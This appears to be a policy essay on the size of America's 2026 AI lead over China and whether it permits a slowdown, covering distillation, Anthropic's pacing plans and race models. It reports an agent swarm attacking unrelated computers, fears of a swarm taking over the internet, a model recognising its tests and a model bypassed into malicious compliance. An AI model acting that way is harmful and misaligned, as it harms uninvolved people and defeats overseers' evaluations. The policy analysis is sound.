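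The comparison with the missile gap is weak on the central point. Many Americans then believed that their country was behind when it was ahead, but most current estimates put the United States ahead of China in AI, including Recorded Future's May 2025 estimate of a three-to-six-month lead. If anyone is exaggerating the Chinese threat, they are mostly understating the American lead.

The evidence about Chinese AI is also much better than the evidence about Soviet missiles, which were secret. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and test it. DeepSeek publicly admitted that its model was behind, whereas Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have. Chinese companies sometimes make flattering claims, but outsiders can check many of them within weeks.

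Interests still affect how people describe the lead. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and both requests are more urgent if the lead is fragile. But its paper put the lead at "at least several months", well within the range of independent estimates, so this was not threat inflation. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially". The two statements are compatible, because officials can agree about the size of the lead but disagree about whether it is large enough.

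American analysts overestimated Soviet strength in the missile gap, but at other times they underestimated it. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and in the 1960s they underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. They could likewise underestimate China if its companies stopped publishing their best models, or if its government had a capable model that nobody outside knew about.

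### What could settle the question

Satellite photographs settled the argument over missiles in 1961 because both sides agreed on what to count. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, and Epoch already estimates it from customs records and chip production. But a better estimate would not show how well each company uses its chips or how much it learns from its rivals.

An independent organisation could test both countries' models on the same unpublished questions. This would answer the complaint about CAISI's private tests, especially if both governments trusted the tester. American and Chinese companies would also have to give the tester access to their unreleased models. Even then, the result would soon be out of date, because AI rankings can change within months, while a missile site took years to build. Kimi K3 fell six places in about two months.

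The dispute over distillation may be easier to resolve, because American companies have begun to block the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right, China's lag should grow from about 6.5 months towards 13 as its companies lose access. If the lag stays near six months, either distillation mattered less than IFP thought or Chinese companies found other ways to distil. ChinaTalk describes resellers in China who offer access to Claude through foreign computers, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data.

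A longer lag would not prove IFP right either, because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. To separate the two causes, analysts would need to know how much computing power each Chinese company lost and how much distillation it was still doing.

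## How large a lead would permit an AI slowdown, the positions in 2026

Most estimates in 2026 put American AI models several months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether the United States could safely slow down depends on the size of that lead, how much of it the country needs to keep, and what China would do in the meantime. President Trump and his officials rejected a slowdown however large the lead. Anthropic wanted the United States to build a larger lead and slow down while still ahead. Some analysts thought the existing lead would survive a slowdown. Opponents of the race argued that no lead would remove the danger.

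### No lead is large enough

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set a goal of unchallenged American dominance in technology. Like Sullivan's 2022 standard for chips, it specified no lead at which the United States could ease off. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this approach to 2021 and 2022, when Washington's concern shifted from AI misuse in general to China in particular. Policymakers then combined support for faster development at home with efforts to slow China's.

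Trump restated the goal in September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Mint's *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI* reports that he said the United States could not afford to lose the race and called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

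Trump said that the United States was leading "and will continue to do so", and Bessent had described China as substantially behind. They objected to a slowdown because of what they thought was at stake, so a more accurate estimate of Chinese models would probably not have changed their minds.

The best argument for their position is that a mistake might be permanent. AI models already help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If that process speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become decisive. The United States was able to resume nuclear testing quickly when the Soviet Union ended the moratorium in 1961, but a country that paused AI development at the wrong moment might never catch up.

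There is also evidence that Chinese companies would keep developing AI during an American slowdown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts an argument by the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed out that Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, shortly after a public call to prohibit such systems. The institute warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

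Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it should be and how long it should last. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all three irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for the argument about permanent mistakes, because an AI system that could make one country's victory irreversible could also make a loss of control irreversible.

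### Anthropic's plan for a larger lead

The idea of using part of a lead for safety predates the 2026 debate. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because countries in a tight race would abandon caution. Amodei suggested in a ChinaTalk interview that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. He wanted export controls to create the lead, and admitted that the plan "may be futile".

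In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. In its favourable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic presented this lead as a goal and did not promise to slow down once the United States had it. It said the extra time would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI.

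Anthropic argued that companies in a close race would release models without adequate safety measures, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. It also expected talks with China on AI safety to go better if the United States had a large lead. As evidence that it matters who leads, it cited a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This supports Anthropic's concern about Chinese models, but it does not show that American companies would become more careful if their lead grew.

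In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed that, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

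Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he opposed a unilateral American slowdown while Chinese companies were free to advance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make limits easier to negotiate later.

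If a dangerous swarm could appear within a year, a stronger negotiating position in three to five years may come too late. Amodei partly avoided this problem by asking for evaluators and cooperation among democratic countries without waiting for a larger lead.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic would slow down slightly on its own. The company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wanted Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

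Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. Anthropic therefore gave up some of this smaller lead without waiting for one of 12 to 24 months. Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now thought the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

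Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes, optimistically, that once self-improvement takes off, Claude would need six more generations to reach the capability he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, longer than most estimates of the American lead. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Even so, the United States might have to risk its whole lead under the proposed law, but very little of it under Anthropic's voluntary wait.

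### What a nine-month lead would allow

Epoch's average lag of seven months, plus the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models, gives a lead of nine months. Suppose a planner takes this as the median and gives it a lognormal spread with a sigma of 0.5. The true lead then has a four in five chance of lying between 4.7 and 17.1 months. The lead that the planner can count on with 90 per cent confidence is

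9 × exp(−0.5 × 1.28) = 4.7 months.

Suppose also that a slowdown means stopping completely while China continues at its usual speed, so the lead shrinks by a month every month. How long the stop can last then depends on how much lead must remain.

| Required margin | Time the leader can spend, with 90 per cent confidence | Chance that the true lead exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4.7 months | Certain, by assumption |
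| 3 months | 1.7 months | 99% |
| 12 months | None, because the lead is 7.3 months too short | 28% |

A leader willing to end up level could stop for nearly five months. If it required a margin of three months, it could accept Anthropic's six-week delay but little more. If the required margin were the low end of Anthropic's goal, it could not slow down at all. With the same spread, the median lead would have to exceed 22.8 months before the leader could slow down and still keep that margin.

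Better intelligence would help only some leaders. If it halved sigma to 0.25 and left the median at nine months, the lead a planner could count on would rise to 6.5 months. A leader that required a three-month margin could then spend 3.5 months, twice as much as before. A leader that required 12 months would still have nothing to spend, and the chance that its true lead was large enough would fall from 28 to about 13 per cent.

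### Would China slow down too?

These figures are too pessimistic if an American slowdown would also slow China. ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to avoid the wind, for the ways Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. These include distillation and using methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

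ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI on its own without losing its lead. It considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits the computing power that companies use or their use of AI to automate research. In the second, companies wait longer to release finished models.

Limiting computing power shortens a lead less than proportionally, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power. By the formula based on the Institute for Progress estimate, American companies that gave up half their computing power would see their lead before distillation shrink from 13 months to 9.75. Distillation would reduce that to 3.25 months if it still saved China 6.5 months, or to 4.9 months if it closed half the lead. If American companies gave up three-quarters of their computing power, the lead after distillation would be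 between zero and 3.25 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore holds for a moderate cut but is doubtful for a severe one.

Release delays might reduce the American lead even less. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies hold their models back an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries may change little. But ChinaTalk points out that holding back finished models does not slow the growth of capabilities. A company could still use an unreleased model to build its successor, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

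A country that stops its rival from distilling its models lengthens its lead but gives up part of this effect. If Anthropic's measures against distillation work and China falls 13 months behind, Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

Other writers think ChinaTalk's conclusion is plausible or even too cautious. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slower pace to endanger the Western lead. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially when judged by whether Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves instead of catching up with it. mtslive, in *America First*, also suggests that American companies could slow down together and stay ahead, but calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign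 model depends on the public capabilities of American ones.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the government prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one, beginning with measures that would cost little if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. These preparations would allow the United States to act quickly if it had to, as spare missile factories would have done in 1961, but they would not settle how large a lead is enough.

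### The case against waiting for a lead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that trying to win the race could cause the disasters a lead is supposed to prevent. The rival might win anyway, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. A lead over China would not protect the United States from a system it had built and could not control.

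Rendall and colleagues argue that a lead could raise the risk of war because of how it would look to the other side. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent in this way might act quickly in a crisis, even if its fear was mistaken. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

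According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. A larger lead does little to create that confidence, and may destroy it if the leader gains that lead by restricting what its rival can buy.

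Beijing's reply to Amodei's September essay somewhat supports this view. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to limit its chips, computing power and models.

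But China had its own reasons to object, since it wants access to American chips. The ministry also treated one executive's essay as if it were American policy. Its hostile statement does not show that Chinese companies would develop AI any faster, and it did not prevent all cooperation. Later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Alibaba's investment is evidence that at least one Chinese company has that ambition, but it does not show that China has a national programme. Verification is the harder problem. Nixon could risk Soviet cheating on biological weapons because he relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but it is unclear what deterrent a country that stopped developing AI could rely on.

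### What race models find about uncertainty

Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, model a contest between a leading state and a weaker one. Each chooses to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Their model has four possible outcomes:

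- both states pause because a catastrophe would be so costly;
- both states race because each fears the other's victory more;
- both states would rather pause, but only if each trusts the other to do the same;
- the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

A simpler calculation with the same 15 per cent shows how the cost of a catastrophe affects the lead a state needs. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs C. If both states race, the leader wins with probability q. If it pauses while its rival races, it still wins with probability p. Assume that the risk comes only from the winner's system, and that a state which pauses and still wins has a safe one. The leader does better by pausing if

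p > 0.85 × q / (1 + 0.15 × C).

If q is 0.9 and a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), the leader should pause if it would still win at least 67 per cent of the time. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, 31 per cent is enough. Two officials who agree about the lead and the risk of a catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether to pause if they differ over how bad it would be.

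Roussel and colleagues also examine uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. Raising this uncertainty from low to moderate makes pausing rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that racing would bring victory. A smaller advantage for the winner has a similar effect. They compare only two levels of uncertainty, so still more uncertainty might not help. They have not published the model in a peer-reviewed journal.

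In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competitors can give up safety for speed, and knowing more about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. A competitor that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few corners could put it ahead, but without that knowledge it cannot tell whether the extra risk would gain it anything. In the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, discussed at the start, better information can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

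These results can be reconciled with the newsvendor formula, in which poor information about a rival leads to a larger build-up. The planner in that formula buys missiles and does not expect them to cause a disaster at home, whereas a state developing dangerous AI has to weigh defeat against the harm its own haste might cause. Uncertainty about the rival can therefore raise the lead the state wants while giving it less reason to take risks with safety.

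The New Indian Express applies the Roussel model to Amodei's September essay and places his plan in the case where the leader pauses and the weaker state races. It argues that, in the model, the weaker state stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This is a fair criticism of how little Amodei wrote about sharing information on AI incidents with Beijing. But it understates what chip controls might do, because the model also includes the capability gap, and a larger gap would give the weaker state less chance of overtaking a leader that paused.

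### The rule inside AI companies

AI companies apply a version of the restraint rule to each other. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now decides what lead counts as "significant", and the competitor can be another American company.

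That makes the condition hard to meet, since Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI added a related exception to its safety framework in 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as 80,000 Hours explains. If two companies both have such rules, one can free the other from its promise by releasing a risky model.

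OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both slowed down briefly without a large lead. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra even though outside testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it could often recognise a test. While Anthropic was preparing its six-week delay, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

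### Whether the companies gain from the threat

Anthropic estimates China's progress, recommends how the government should respond and competes with the Chinese companies its recommendations would hurt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was also ahead of its American competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed new rules for the industry. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier companies would favour those that can afford large legal teams. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in the Chinese press that Anthropic competes with open Chinese models.

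Anthropic answers that it has given up business for its principles. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse service to firms majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever those firms operated. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. He also says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants outside evaluators to check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

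Refusing Chinese customers costs Anthropic revenue, but it also makes it harder for competitors to distil its models, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to act against its own interest. The training delay is better evidence, because it gives both American and Chinese competitors time to catch up. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

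Anthropic's proposals for tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors without slowing Anthropic, so it gains if the government decides the country needs a larger lead. Its proposal for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic too, but it would also slow all its American competitors at the same time.
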